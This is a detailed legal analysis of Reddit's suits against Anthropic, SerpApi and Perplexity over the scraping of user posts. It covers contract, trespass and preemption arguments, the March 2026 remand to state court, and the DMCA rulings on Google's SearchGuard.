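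Reddit claims in its complaint that Anthropic was enriched by "tens of billions of dollars". That seems far too high, since Stempel reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $3 billion, and Reddit's posts were one of many inputs to Claude. The price of the licence Anthropic avoided buying would be a more sensible measure, and Google reportedly pays about $60 million a year for its licence.

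To prove **trespass to chattels**, Reddit must show that Anthropic intentionally interfered with its property without permission and did some harm. Reddit alleges that the bots used server capacity that would otherwise have served people. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a case about a former employee's mass emails to Intel staff, the California Supreme Court held that an electronic message is not a trespass if it neither damages a computer system nor impairs its functioning. McCarthy objected that Reddit had not said whether its capacity fell by 20% or by 0.00002%. Based on the one figure Reddit has given, the drop looks closer to 0.00002%. Reddit's answer is that the damage would be serious if other companies did the same, but Reddit would need either much larger numbers from before May 2024 or a court willing to count a threatened harm.

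To prove **tortious interference with contract**, Reddit must show that it had a valid contract with someone else, that Anthropic knew of it and intentionally disrupted it, and that Reddit suffered a loss as a result. The contracts at issue are with Reddit's users, to whom Reddit says it has promised privacy, control over their posts, and safeguards when it licenses those posts. Reddit alleges four acts of interference: refusing a licence with those safeguards, bypassing the Compliance API, training without any way to honour deletions, and continuing to scrape after the warning.

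McCarthy considered this Reddit's strongest claim, mainly because it concerns promises to users rather than copying, but the facts behind it look weaker. A company is normally free to turn down a contract, so refusing a licence is not much of a wrong by itself. "Bypassing" the Compliance API seems to mean not using it. Cohen and Lawn read the complaint as accusing Anthropic of unauthorised access to that interface, but The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude* reports that Anthropic never connected to it, which fits Reddit's own account better. Reddit will also have to identify a promise to users that it could no longer keep, though it can still delete a post from its own site and notify its licensees. Continued scraping after a warning is the most convincing of the four acts.

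**Unfair competition.** Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three, but a private company must also have lost money or property as a result. Reddit bases the "unlawful" part on the alleged trespass and interference, so that part depends on those claims. It argues that Anthropic acted unfairly by taking content that others pay for. It bases the "fraudulent" part on the block-list statement, and Loeb & Loeb add Anthropic's public assurance that it honours robots.txt.

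The logs matter most to the fraud theory, because a judge or jury could easily understand a public statement followed by 100,000 successful visits. But Reddit may struggle to show that the statement, rather than the scraping, caused it any loss, because it had its own logs and could check whether Anthropic had stopped.

### What Reddit asked for, and the first replies

Reddit wants lost licence fees, Anthropic's profits from Reddit posts, and punitive damages, but it has not named a total. It also wants a jury trial and specific performance, which is a court order to carry out a contract. The complaint contains no copyright claim, so Reddit can't ask for the fixed sums per work that US copyright law sometimes allows. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, said copyright claims were harder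 to prove and state law gave Reddit "more levers".

The most threatening request is for an injunction, which Stempel describes as a ban on using Reddit content commercially. The Decoder reports that Reddit also wants Anthropic to delete every model and data set containing Reddit content and to stop selling Claude. An order that broad could force Anthropic to withdraw models and train replacements. A court might well consider that excessive, especially since Reddit sells the same permission to other companies, so its loss can be measured in money. Even a small chance of such an order would give Anthropic a reason to settle.

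In Anthropic's first public response, a spokesperson said the company disagreed with Reddit's claims and would defend itself "vigorously", but did not address the logs or the paper. Anthropic had argued in a 2023 letter to the US Copyright Office, quoted by O'Brien, that Claude's training was "a quintessentially lawful use of materials" because it copied text only to analyse it statistically. That argument concerned copyright infringement, which Reddit had not alleged.

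Lee said Reddit believed in an open internet but would not tolerate companies exploiting its content "without any return for redditors or respect for their privacy". Reddit does not pay redditors under its own licences either. In Goldman's view, Reddit does not object to other companies profiting from its users' writing and "just needs its vig" (its cut).

Lee told Bloomberg that he saw the lawsuit as the last way to get Anthropic to resume negotiations, and that Reddit would prefer an agreement out of court because litigation could take a long time. A licence would also bring in money every year, while damages would come late and probably only once.

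## Federal or state court: from removal in July 2025 to remand in March 2026

On July 3, 2025, four weeks after Reddit sued in San Francisco Superior Court, Anthropic removed the case to federal court. The companies argued for almost nine months about whether Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. Judge Trina Thompson then decided that they were not and remanded the case to state court.

The argument could have ended the lawsuit because Reddit doesn't own its users' posts. If a federal judge had decided that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims, the company would have needed copyrights that mostly belong to other people. Adam Eisgrau of the Chamber of Progress, a lobby group backed by large technology companies, told Bloomberg Government that the federal court should keep the suit "just long enough to dismiss it".

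### How a state case gets into federal court

US federal courts can hear only cases that the Constitution and Congress assign to them, and a defendant can generally remove a case from state to federal court only if the plaintiff could have filed it there. A dispute between citizens of different states can qualify, but Reddit and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations with main offices in San Francisco. Anthropic therefore had to show that the case arose under federal law.

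The plaintiff normally decides whether a case is heard in federal or state court. Judges look at the claims in the complaint, so a plaintiff who brings only state-law claims can usually stay in state court, even if the defendant has a federal defence that would win the case. For example, if a landlord sues for unpaid rent and the tenant replies that a federal statute excuses the payment, the state judge keeps the case and applies the federal statute.

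Anthropic relied on an exception called complete preemption. Ordinary preemption is a defence that federal law overrides a state-law claim, and either a state or a federal court can dismiss the claim on that ground. Complete preemption gives a federal court the power to hear the case. It applies in the few fields where Congress has displaced state law so thoroughly that courts treat a state-law claim as a federal one from the start, whatever the plaintiff called it.

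In its motion to remand, Reddit quoted a 2003 decision in which an appeals court counted only three statutes that the US Supreme Court had given this effect. They concern labor contracts, employee benefits and the interest that national banks charge. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had never decided whether the Copyright Act also had this effect. District judges in the region had still considered removals on this basis, using the Ninth Circuit's test for ordinary preemption.

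The test comes from section 301 of the Copyright Act. State law protected unpublished works and federal law protected published ones until 1976, when Congress passed the Act and created a single federal system. Section 301 prevents the states from recreating their own systems. It preempts a state-law claim only if the work is of a kind that copyright covers and the state-law right is equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy the work, adapt it, distribute copies or display it publicly.

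Courts judge equivalence by looking for an extra element, something the plaintiff must prove besides copying that makes the claim different in kind. Suppose an editor copies an author's unpublished novel. A claim that the editor copied it without permission is a copyright claim, even if the complaint calls it something else. If the editor had promised to keep the manuscript secret, a claim for breaking that promise would also require proof of the promise. A detail that only makes the copying worse, such as bad intent, normally doesn't change the kind of claim.

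Anthropic's notice of removal applied this argument only to the contract, unjust enrichment and tortious interference claims and parts of the unfair competition claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit’s AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025). Loeb & Loeb write that Anthropic called all five claims preempted, but Anthropic had conceded that the trespass claim was not. It didn't need all five to be preempted, because a federal court with power over one claim can usually hear closely related state claims too. Reddit asked the court to send those related claims back to state court if it kept any others.

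The rules on removal favored Reddit. The defendant has to justify removal, and under Ninth Circuit precedent judges must reject federal jurisdiction "if there is any doubt" about the right to remove. Reddit could therefore win remand by leaving the judge unsure whether its claims fell under copyright law, without proving that they were clearly outside it.

### Contract or copyright?

Before arguing any of this, the companies tried to settle. On the day of the removal, they asked the federal court to pause the case for mediation, which took place on August 1 and failed. Reddit had hoped the suit would bring Anthropic back to negotiations, and within two months it did. Reddit filed its motion to remand on August 29.

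In its reply on September 16, Anthropic said the "essence" of the complaint was that it had copied users' posts without paying Reddit licence fees, in a passage quoted in MLex's *Anthropic argues for keeping Reddit data scraping lawsuit in federal court* (2025). It argued that this was a "quintessential copyright claim". Anthropic said Reddit had relabelled the claim as contract and tort because Reddit did not own the copyrights, and that "mere labels" could not change what the suit was about.

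The case does have a lot to do with copyright. Training Claude on posts requires copying them, and lost licence fees are what a copyright owner would ask for. If Anthropic's crawlers had visited Reddit and saved nothing, Reddit probably would not have sued. A Reddit spokesperson exaggerated in telling Bloomberg Government that the case "isn’t about copyright at all".

Whether section 301 preempts a claim depends on what the plaintiff has to prove, not on why the plaintiff chose that claim. For its contract claim, Reddit relied on Ryan v. Editions Limited West, a 2015 Ninth Circuit decision that said contract claims generally have the extra element needed to avoid preemption. The reasoning is that a contract binds only the people who made it, while a copyright binds everyone. Reddit said it wanted to hold Anthropic to its own promise, not to control what strangers did with the posts.

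That distinction works better for a negotiated contract than for the terms of a public website. If everyone who visits Reddit accepts its User Agreement, the agreement binds almost anyone who could copy a post from the site, and Reddit's contract rights begin to resemble a copyright.

Reddit also noted that the User Agreement covers more than copying, for instance by forbidding visitors to overburden or disrupt the service. Among other cases, it cited Cvent v. Eventbrite (2010), in which a federal court in Virginia held that a contract claim based on a website's scraping ban was different in kind from a copyright claim. It also cited a 2023 ruling by Judge Susan Illston that some allegations about scraping competitors' sites in violation of their terms fell outside section 301. Illston had the Anthropic case when Reddit cited her ruling, but it had passed to Thompson by the time the court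 decided the motion.

On tortious interference, Reddit argued that its promises to users concerned privacy and control over their posts, which are not rights under copyright. The fraud part of its unfair competition claim required proof of a false statement, which a copyright infringement claim does not require.

Reddit's argument on unjust enrichment was weaker. Reddit said the extra element was that Anthropic had enriched itself by breaking the User Agreement. But this claim is Reddit's fallback in case a court finds there was no contract. Without a contract, there would be no broken promise to distinguish the claim from a copyright claim. Reddit did find decisions that let such alternative claims survive preemption, including one from a federal court in Arizona in 2024.

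### X Corp. v. Bright Data

Anthropic's strongest precedent came from another judge in the same federal district. X Corp., owner of the social network formerly called Twitter, sued Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data and scraping tools. X brought the same five kinds of claim that Reddit later brought against Anthropic, plus one for misappropriation. Its business also resembled Reddit's. Users owned their posts and gave X a non-exclusive licence, X's terms forbade scraping, and X sold access to the posts through its API. Judge William Alsup dismissed the entire complaint in May 2024 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Dismissing Complaint*).

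Alsup separated X's objections to Bright Data's use of X's servers from X's objections to the scraping and sale of posts. The server claims failed because X had not alleged any specific harm. He noted that a scraper might even burden a server less than a person does, since it can fetch one item where a browser might load dozens. He also rejected X's fraud theory because he did not consider it deceptive to use several internet addresses or to hide one's own. Reddit's fraud claim is more specific because it is based on a public statement by an Anthropic spokesperson.

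X's objections to scraping and selling failed because they conflicted with the Copyright Act. The licence X got from its users gave it no right to stop others from copying their posts, but X claimed that right through its terms of service. The terms also left no room for fair use, because anyone copying posts would need X's permission and probably have to pay. They also restricted the copying of likes, user names and short comments, which copyright leaves free for everyone. Alsup wrote that X wanted to "yank into its private domain and hold for sale information open to all".

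He also considered why X did not require users to transfer their copyrights. If X owned the posts, it might lose protections that shield websites from liability for what their users write. In his view, X wanted to keep those protections and still charge for copying as an owner would. Reddit's non-exclusive licence exposes it to the same criticism.

A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We’ve Been Waiting For*, calls the passage on fair use the crux of the decision, but concedes that critics might accuse Alsup of nearly treating fair use as a right in itself, when it is usually only a defence to infringement. If courts follow Alsup, Reddit will find it much harder to avoid fair use by suing for breach of contract. A defendant could argue that the contract claim is invalid because it would stop people from making fair use of posts.

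The ruling gave Anthropic a good argument for defeating the contract claim but a poor one for keeping it in federal court. Alsup was deciding whether X's claims could succeed, and nobody had asked him to send the case to a state court. He also relied on conflict preemption, which overrides state law that obstructs the purposes of a federal statute, and did not apply the equivalence test in section 301. He wrote that contract rights could conflict with copyright law even if they were not "equivalent" to it. As Reddit pointed out in its motion, the Ninth Circuit had held that conflict preemption is only a defence and cannot justify removal.

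The ruling has limits even as a defence. A district judge's decision does not bind other district judges or state judges, and Alsup acknowledged that the Ninth Circuit had not ruled on the question. He also wrote that copyright law should not preempt similar claims by a social media company that was protecting its users' privacy. He denied X this exception because it was happy to let others copy the posts "so long as it gets paid".

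Like X, Reddit lets others copy users' posts if they pay. Reddit has a better case for the exception than X had in May 2024, because its licences require buyers to honour deletions, but this mainly helps its interference claim. In its contract claim, Reddit seeks lost licence fees, which is much the same as what X sought.

Part of Alsup's decision favors Reddit. Bright Data argued that it no longer had a contract with X because it had closed its account. Alsup replied that Bright Data had kept scraping while knowing X's terms, which was enough to bind a sophisticated company. Reddit could make the same argument against Anthropic if it can show when Anthropic learned of the User Agreement.

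In November 2024 Alsup allowed X to bring amended trespass and unfair competition claims. X had considerably improved its allegations, which he described in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (Alsup, 2024). It now alleged that scrapers made up only 3% to 5% of its traffic but as much as 99% of requests to some parts of the site, causing occasional server failures and forcing it to spend more than $100 million a year on extra server capacity. Reddit's allegation of more than 100,000 visits seems much less detailed, and Reddit will probably need similar detail if Anthropic challenges the trespass claim.

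### The hearing on March 24

On Friday, March 20, 2026, Thompson issued a tentative ruling, which lets the lawyers know what they have to argue against. MLex's *Reddit scraping suit against Anthropic belongs in state court* (2026) quotes her view that none of the claims sought to enforce "rights equivalent to those protected by copyright". At the hearing the following Tuesday, she seemed reluctant to change her mind, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Primed to Remand Reddit’s Anthropic AI Scraping Suit* (2026). She pressed Anthropic's lawyer, Ragesh Tangri, on his argument that scraping was the same as copying.

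*Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports, drawing on the transcript, that Anthropic's counsel agreed with Thompson that the User Agreement allows bots onto the site but prohibits scraping. This sounds like a concession because it suggests that Reddit's terms regulate how visitors behave, but it also fits Anthropic's argument. If a bot may read a page and breaks the agreement only when it saves the text, then the agreement forbids copying.

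Much of the dispute is about what "scraping" adds to "copying". Someone who retypes a Reddit thread by hand has copied it without scraping it, so a ban on scraping restricts the method as well as the result. Whether the method makes a claim different in kind from a claim about copying is debatable, especially since a company can hardly copy millions of posts any other way.

### Thompson's order

Thompson signed the final order on Saturday, March 28, and the court entered it in the record on Monday, March 30. The tentative ruling came on March 20, which some reports mistakenly give as the date of the remand.

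Thompson agreed with Anthropic that Reddit's content was the kind of work that copyright covers. Reddit insists that its case has nothing to do with copyright, but this finding did it no harm, because Anthropic also had to show that Reddit's claims were equivalent to copyright claims. Thompson found that they were not, because each contained an extra element.

For breach of contract, she pointed to the User Agreement's limits on how visitors access the site and its ban on conduct that impairs Reddit's systems, according to Loeb & Loeb. Both terms differ from copyright. But the ban on impairing systems does little to address Reddit's main grievance, since Anthropic could have trained Claude on Reddit posts without slowing the site's servers. The limits on access matter more, and they again raise the question of whether scraping is different from copying.

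Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026) quotes Thompson's reasons on unjust enrichment. Reddit had alleged that Anthropic bypassed technical safeguards, broke the rules on access, misrepresented its compliance and exploited the platform without permission. Thompson thought this conduct went beyond profiting from copied text. However, an extra element should be something the claim requires, and a plaintiff can prove unjust enrichment without proving that anyone bypassed a safeguard or told a lie.

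This is the least convincing part of the order, and another federal judge has since reached the opposite result on similar claims. Loeb & Loeb reports that the judge in Reddit's New York suit against SerpApi and Perplexity found its unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims preempted, because bypassing technical barriers did not make them different in kind from copyright claims. That decision concerned New York law, so it does not overrule Thompson's.

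She treated trespass to chattels the same way as unjust enrichment. The trespass result was never in doubt, because Anthropic had conceded the point and a trespass claim requires interference with physical property such as servers.

Thompson recognised that tortious interference claims can fail when the plaintiff only wants compensation for infringement. She decided that Reddit was instead trying to protect the privacy it had promised its users by contract, and that Anthropic had allegedly bypassed measures meant to protect that privacy. This is her strongest reasoning, because a copyright owner does not have to prove anything about privacy. It also resembles the exception Alsup described in the X case.

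Thompson found an extra element in each of the three parts of the unfair competition claim. For the "unlawful" part, it was the alleged trespass and interference. For the "fraudulent" part, it was Anthropic's allegedly false assurance about robots.txt. For the "unfair" part, it was the allegation that Anthropic had misappropriated Reddit's content and gained an advantage by doing so. This last allegation is hard to distinguish from a complaint about copying, but the other two parts of the claim don't depend on it.

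### What the order leaves open

When Thompson issued the order, there had been no trial, and Anthropic had not yet had to answer the allegations. Even so, some sentences in the order read as if Reddit had already won. According to Rijo, Thompson wrote that the User Agreement was a binding contract between the two companies, and that Reddit had met its burden of proof on intentional interference with its users' contracts.

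Reddit itself had explained in its motion that a judge deciding on remand may consider only the complaint and the notice of removal. Reddit also had no burden of proof at that stage, because Anthropic had to justify federal jurisdiction. The statements are best read as describing what would follow if Reddit's allegations were true. At the hearing, Anthropic's counsel had called the contract theory "an allegation of a bargain".

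Reddit therefore still has to prove that Anthropic accepted the User Agreement, that the bots in Reddit's logs belonged to Anthropic, and that their visits did some harm, and the remand order offers little help in proving these points.

The order also does not prevent Anthropic from raising preemption again. Thompson concluded that the Copyright Act does not preempt Reddit's claims, but she was deciding whether they belonged in federal court, under rules that resolved any doubt in Reddit's favor. In state court, Anthropic can raise section 301 as an ordinary defense without overcoming that presumption. It can also argue conflict preemption, which was never a valid ground for removal but which Bright Data argued successfully.

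Crowell & Moring expects the decision to encourage other plaintiffs to bring contract and privacy claims over AI training, either alone or alongside copyright claims. That seems likely, since suing in state court now looks more practical. But plaintiffs who copy Reddit's approach will still have to address preemption in state court.

### Why Anthropic could not appeal

AI Law Wiki's *Reddit v Anthropic Remand 2026* (2026) wrongly states that Anthropic may appeal the remand order. Under subsection (d) of the U.S. Code's *28 USC 1447*, an order sending a case back to state court "is not reviewable on appeal or otherwise", except in certain civil rights cases and cases removed by federal officers. Neither exception applies to a dispute between two companies over scraping.

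The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the ban somewhat in *Thermtron Products, Inc. v. Hermansdorfer* (1976). It allowed review of an order by a judge who had sent a case back because his docket was too crowded, a reason the statute did not recognise. The statute expressly covers Thompson's reason, which was that the federal court lacked jurisdiction.

Her remand order would be unreviewable even if she had misunderstood the law. In Gravitt v. Southwestern Bell (1977), an appeals court had ordered a trial judge to withdraw a remand because he had applied the wrong principles in deciding that he lacked jurisdiction. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that the appeals court had no power to review such an order by any route. In Kircher v. Putnam Funds (2006), the Court applied the ban on review even though the trial judge, in deciding on jurisdiction, had also decided whether a federal statute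 barred the investors' claims.

The rule spares the parties years of appeals about which court should hear a case, but it also means that nobody can correct a mistaken remand. The Supreme Court limited the effect of such mistakes in Kircher by explaining that the state court can still reject the federal judge's reasoning. So a San Francisco judge can disagree with Thompson about preemption, but can't send the case back to her. Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked a San Francisco judge to disagree with her in August 2026.

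## The suit against SerpApi, Perplexity and others, October 2025 to November 2026

On October 22, 2025, Reddit sued SerpApi, Oxylabs, AWMProxy and Perplexity in federal court in Manhattan. The suit relied on a different legal theory from the one against Anthropic, and Reddit filed it while a federal judge in California was still deciding which court should hear the Anthropic case. Reddit alleges that the first three companies collect its users' posts from Google's search results and sell them, and that Perplexity buys posts from at least one of them to answer its users' questions.

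On this account, the defendants got Reddit's text without visiting Reddit. Reddit's contract and trespass claims against Anthropic depend on such visits, and it made neither claim in New York. It relied mainly on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans bypassing technical locks.

### The route through Google

In an example from Reddit's complaint, a Google search for "classic movies" returns snippets of Reddit threads, which a scraper can copy. Reddit compares the scrapers to bank robbers who can't get into the vault and hold up the armoured truck instead. Unlike the money in an armoured truck, though, the snippets are visible to anyone who searches Google.

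SerpApi, based in Austin, Texas, sells software developers an interface that runs Google searches for them and returns the results as structured data. Oxylabs, a Lithuanian company, sells a similar service and access to proxy servers, which hide where a request comes from. AWMProxy also sells proxies. Reddit says that a Russian operator previously ran AWMProxy in connection with a criminal botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and that AWMProxy has since resumed business. Perplexity is the alleged customer.

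Google launched SearchGuard in January 2025 to keep automated programs out of its search results. It sets tests that a person or an ordinary browser can pass but a simple program can't. Reddit alleges that the three scrapers get past these tests by making automated searches look like those of many separate people. SerpApi and Oxylabs both advertise that their products avoid Google's blocks, so Reddit should have little trouble showing what the products do, but whether section 1201 forbids it is a harder question.

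According to figures Reddit subpoenaed from Google, SerpApi allegedly fetched about 1.84 billion results pages containing Reddit material from July 1 to July 13, 2025, while Oxylabs fetched 781 million and AWMProxy fetched 482 million.

The figure of 1.84 billion SerpApi searches in under two weeks is hard to reconcile with the size of the company's business. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) puts SerpApi's staff at about 42, its revenue at "a few million dollars", and its prices at roughly $9 to $25 per thousand searches. Even at the lowest price, that many searches would have cost customers more than $16 million. Large customers may pay much less, and SerpApi may send Google several requests for each search it sells, as Reddit says one of SerpApi's faster services does. Google may also have attributed some other company's traffic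 to SerpApi.

The figures also include every results page with Reddit material on it, regardless of who wanted the page or why. SerpApi names the United Nations and Morgan Stanley among its clients, and some of its customers study news trends or local markets. The figures are therefore good evidence of scraping on a huge scale, but they don't show how much Reddit text reached AI companies.

### The evidence against Perplexity

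Reddit set a trap for Perplexity by creating a test post that, it says, only Google's search engine could crawl and nobody could reach anywhere else on the internet. Within hours, Perplexity's answers reproduced the post's contents.

If the test worked as Reddit describes, it is strong evidence that Perplexity was using Reddit text from Google's results. It is much stronger than the evidence from Claude's answers about its own training in the Anthropic case, because Reddit controlled where the text could go. It is weaker evidence of who took the text. Reddit says the only explanation is that Perplexity or its co-defendants scraped Google, but a scraper outside the lawsuit could also have supplied the post. Reddit connects Perplexity with SerpApi mainly through SerpApi's website, which listed Perplexity as a customer. The test also concerns only retrieval, so it does not contradict Perplexity's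 2024 statement to Reddit that it did not train models on Reddit content.

Perplexity gave that assurance after Reddit sent it a cease-and-desist letter in May 2024. It also promised to respect Reddit's robots.txt file. According to Reddit, Perplexity then cited Reddit forty times as often as before.

That number comes from an April 2025 blog post by the company Xfunnel, whose author wondered whether Perplexity had signed a licence with Reddit. Citations may also have risen because Perplexity was answering more questions or because Google was ranking Reddit higher. Some of the increase may have come before January 2025, when there was no SearchGuard to bypass. Reddit's lawyer conceded at a hearing that the company was not alleging DMCA violations for 2024, according to *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026).

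The rise is more useful as evidence that Perplexity knew Reddit objected and carried on. Perplexity could answer that it kept its promise, since robots.txt governs crawling on Reddit's site and the text came from Google's site. But Reddit had said in its letter that the ban on commercial use applied however Perplexity obtained the posts.

### Access controls and protection of rights

Section 1201(a) covers measures that control access to a copyrighted work, such as the password on a subscription newspaper. It forbids both bypassing these measures and selling tools designed to bypass them. Section 1201(b) covers measures that protect a copyright owner's rights after someone has gained access, such as software that lets a customer read an e-book but not copy it. It forbids selling tools to defeat these measures, but not defeating them.

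A plaintiff can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court treated each results page as a separate act, thirteen days of scraping in July 2025 would cost SerpApi at least $368 billion. A court would be very unlikely to award anything like that, but the possibility gives Reddit leverage that it lacks against Anthropic, where it can't ask for fixed sums. SerpApi may also have to cover its customers' liability, because its website offered those on some plans a "Legal Shield", under which it would assume their liability for scraping.

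SerpApi and Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the case. Perplexity filed first, in January 2026, and objected to the "daisy chain" between itself and any wrongdoing, as Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports. Reddit amended its complaint in February, and both companies filed new motions to dismiss on March 13.

SerpApi (2026) argued that Reddit was trying to turn the DMCA into an anti-scraping statute. SerpApi's software retrieves pages that anyone can see without a password, and the company said that a measure does not control access if the whole public can get past it. It also argued that snippets are too short for copyright to protect, and that Reddit had not shown that scraping the few posts Reddit wrote itself had caused any harm.

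Perplexity (2026) argued that it had not bypassed anything. Users wrote posts, Reddit published them, Google displayed excerpts, and other companies scraped the excerpts before Perplexity allegedly received them. Perplexity said Section 1201 does not make a mere customer liable. Reddit had first alleged that Perplexity "purchased" SerpApi's services, but after the January motion it alleged that Perplexity "used" SerpApi's tools. Perplexity called the change cosmetic.

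Section 1201(a) requires an access control to work with the copyright owner's authority. Perplexity's other main argument was that neither Reddit nor its users had any authority over SearchGuard, because Google alone designed it and decides whom it lets through. Reddit replied in April that the law does not require copyright owners to design or run the access control, and that neither company had even tried to deny bypassing it.

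### The ruling of July 31, 2026

Judge Paul Engelmayer mostly sided with Reddit, ruling only on the motions from SerpApi and Perplexity. He was deciding whether the conduct Reddit alleged, if it occurred, would break the law.

| Claim | Reddit's targets | Result for SerpApi and Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing an access control, section 1201(a)(1)(A) | All four companies | Goes forward against both |
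| Selling tools to bypass an access control, section 1201(a)(2) | SerpApi, Oxylabs | Goes forward against SerpApi |
| Selling tools to defeat protection of rights, section 1201(b) | SerpApi, Oxylabs | Fails |
| Unfair competition | All four companies | Fails |
| Unjust enrichment | All four companies | Fails |
| Civil conspiracy | SerpApi, Perplexity | Goes forward against both |

Reddit first had to show an injury of its own. According to Loeb & Loeb, Engelmayer accepted that the scraping could harm Reddit's copyrights in the posts it had written itself. He also accepted that it could damage Reddit's reputation, because people discuss addiction or fertility more openly when they can delete what they wrote. He found it plausible that Reddit had lost licence fees, since a company that can get posts through SerpApi has less reason to buy a licence.

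Engelmayer responded to SerpApi's point about public pages by comparing SearchGuard to a face-recognition system that opens a house door for residents but not for other visitors. The comparison is imperfect because any person can view a results page, unlike the inside of a private house. But it does counter the argument that a measure must keep everyone out to control access. He also thought some snippets could be original enough for copyright. The rule against protecting short phrases concerns names, titles and slogans, not excerpts of several sentences.

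His reasoning on permission is more open to challenge. He held that copyright owners need only have authorised access controls in general, not the particular one at issue. He found that authority in the rights users grant to Reddit and in Reddit's contract with Google, which connect users to SearchGuard only indirectly. Someone who posted about a medicine in 2015 agreed to Reddit's terms a decade before SearchGuard existed, and Google took its Reddit licence about a year before launching it.

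Perplexity's argument that it was merely a customer failed because Reddit had alleged that Perplexity set the search parameters and "conduct[ed] the actual queries itself". Engelmayer reads section 1201(a)(2) as covering the company that makes a tool for getting past an access control, and section 1201(a)(1)(A) as covering the company that uses it. Perplexity's liability may therefore depend on facts such as whether its engineers sent queries through SerpApi's interface or received finished data, which the contract and query logs should show.

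Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a section 1201 plaintiff must also show that the circumvention is connected to copyright infringement. Engelmayer didn't choose between them, because he thought Reddit's allegations met the requirement anyway. If a later court requires proof of that connection, Perplexity could argue that quoting a few sentences with a link is fair use.

The section 1201(b) claim failed because SearchGuard controls who can see a results page but does not stop anyone who has the page from copying it. Reddit loses little, because its surviving section 1201(a)(2) claim concerns the sale of the same SerpApi tools.

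### Two rulings on preemption

Engelmayer dismissed the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims because he found the Copyright Act preempts them. Four months earlier, in the remand order, Judge Thompson had found the Act did not preempt claims with the same names against Anthropic. Reddit had cited her order in its April brief to Engelmayer.

Anthropic's bots allegedly visited Reddit's servers against its rules, while SerpApi allegedly took everything from Google. Reddit added a footnote to its amended complaint saying that one of the defendants "may" also be scraping its site directly. It did not say which one, and its evidence was a surge in requests from home internet addresses in January 2026. Apart from the bypassing of SearchGuard, the New York complaint is mostly about copied text.

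The two states' unfair competition laws also differ. California's statute covers fraudulent business practices, so Thompson could point to Anthropic's allegedly false assurance about robots.txt. Reddit's New York claim accused the defendants of misappropriating its labour, skill and spending in bad faith. Such a claim is very close to a copyright claim when the material taken is text.

Neither difference fully explains the split over unjust enrichment. The claim is much the same in both states, and both judges applied section 301, a federal statute. They disagreed about federal law, because Thompson counted bypassing technical barriers as an extra element and Engelmayer did not. Procedure probably contributed to the split, since only Thompson had to resolve doubts in Reddit's favor.

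Engelmayer's view seems sounder, since an unjust enrichment claim doesn't require proof of bypassing. His view also has support in his own court. Barry Sookman (2025) reports that Judge Stein's December 2025 ruling in Ziff Davis v. OpenAI followed earlier opinions that the Copyright Act preempts unjust enrichment claims over AI training.

Engelmayer kept the conspiracy claim even though it is also about bypassing SearchGuard. A conspiracy claim has to rest on some other wrong, here the section 1201 violation. Reddit must therefore prove an agreement to circumvent, which a copyright owner suing for infringement does not have to prove.

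His ruling does not directly affect the contract, trespass and interference claims against Anthropic, because Reddit did not bring any of those claims in New York.

### Google's own suit against SerpApi

Google sued SerpApi over SearchGuard on December 19, 2025, in federal court in Northern California. Google estimated that SerpApi sent it hundreds of millions of artificial searches a day. SerpApi replied that Google had built its own search engine "by using swarms of bots", according to MediaPost's *Data Scraper Urges Judge To Throw Out Google Lawsuit*.

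Google built SearchGuard, but it has done worse in court than Reddit. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed its complaint on July 20, 2026, eleven days before Engelmayer ruled. According to PPC Land, she found that SearchGuard does not control access to a protected work when a results page contains no copyrighted content, and Google can't bring that claim again. She let Google try again over pages that include something copyrighted, such as a licensed picture in the information box beside the results.

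Engelmayer distinguished her decision from his own case, reasoning that Google had said only that it had licences, while Reddit had described terms that restricted use and required protection against unauthorised access. Google tried to fix this on August 10 by filing a new complaint that added licensing terms, as *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms* (Southern, 2026) reports. It also dropped its arguments about Google Shopping and Maps. One licence it relied on was Reddit's, which bars Google from letting third parties "extract and independently commercialize" the content.

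Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case again on November 9. Novaknown reports that in her view the Reddit licence did not show that copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard.

This is a problem for Reddit because Engelmayer relied partly on the same licence. The two rulings may still be compatible, since Reddit owns some of the posts and can authorise protection for those directly, and Engelmayer also relied on what users grant Reddit in the User Agreement. Neither judge has to follow the other, and their decisions go to different appeals courts. But SerpApi now has a federal ruling that the licence is not enough, and Reddit will eventually have to prove permission rather than just allege it.

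Google also won several points. Gonzalez Rogers accepted that disguising automated searches can count as circumvention, that Google has the right to sue, and that copyright owners can give permission without a written contract. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) stresses that Gonzalez Rogers did not rule the scraping lawful. She gave Google until November 30 to amend its complaint once more, or the case would end for good.

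### The open-web objection

Mike Masnick considers Reddit's suit more dangerous than a dispute about AI data. He argues in Techdirt that an open web has to be programmable, meaning that people can build new services on existing ones without asking first. In his view, SerpApi offers an unofficial interface to Google's results, and Perplexity uses it to find Reddit threads and link to them, much as a search engine would. He fears that if Reddit can stop this by pointing to Google's bot detection, other companies could use the same argument against search engines and archives.

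He also objects that Reddit neither owns its users' posts nor runs the site that SerpApi scraped. SerpApi made a similar argument after the first dismissal of Google's suit, saying that Google and Reddit "do not own the Internet", according to The Next Web.

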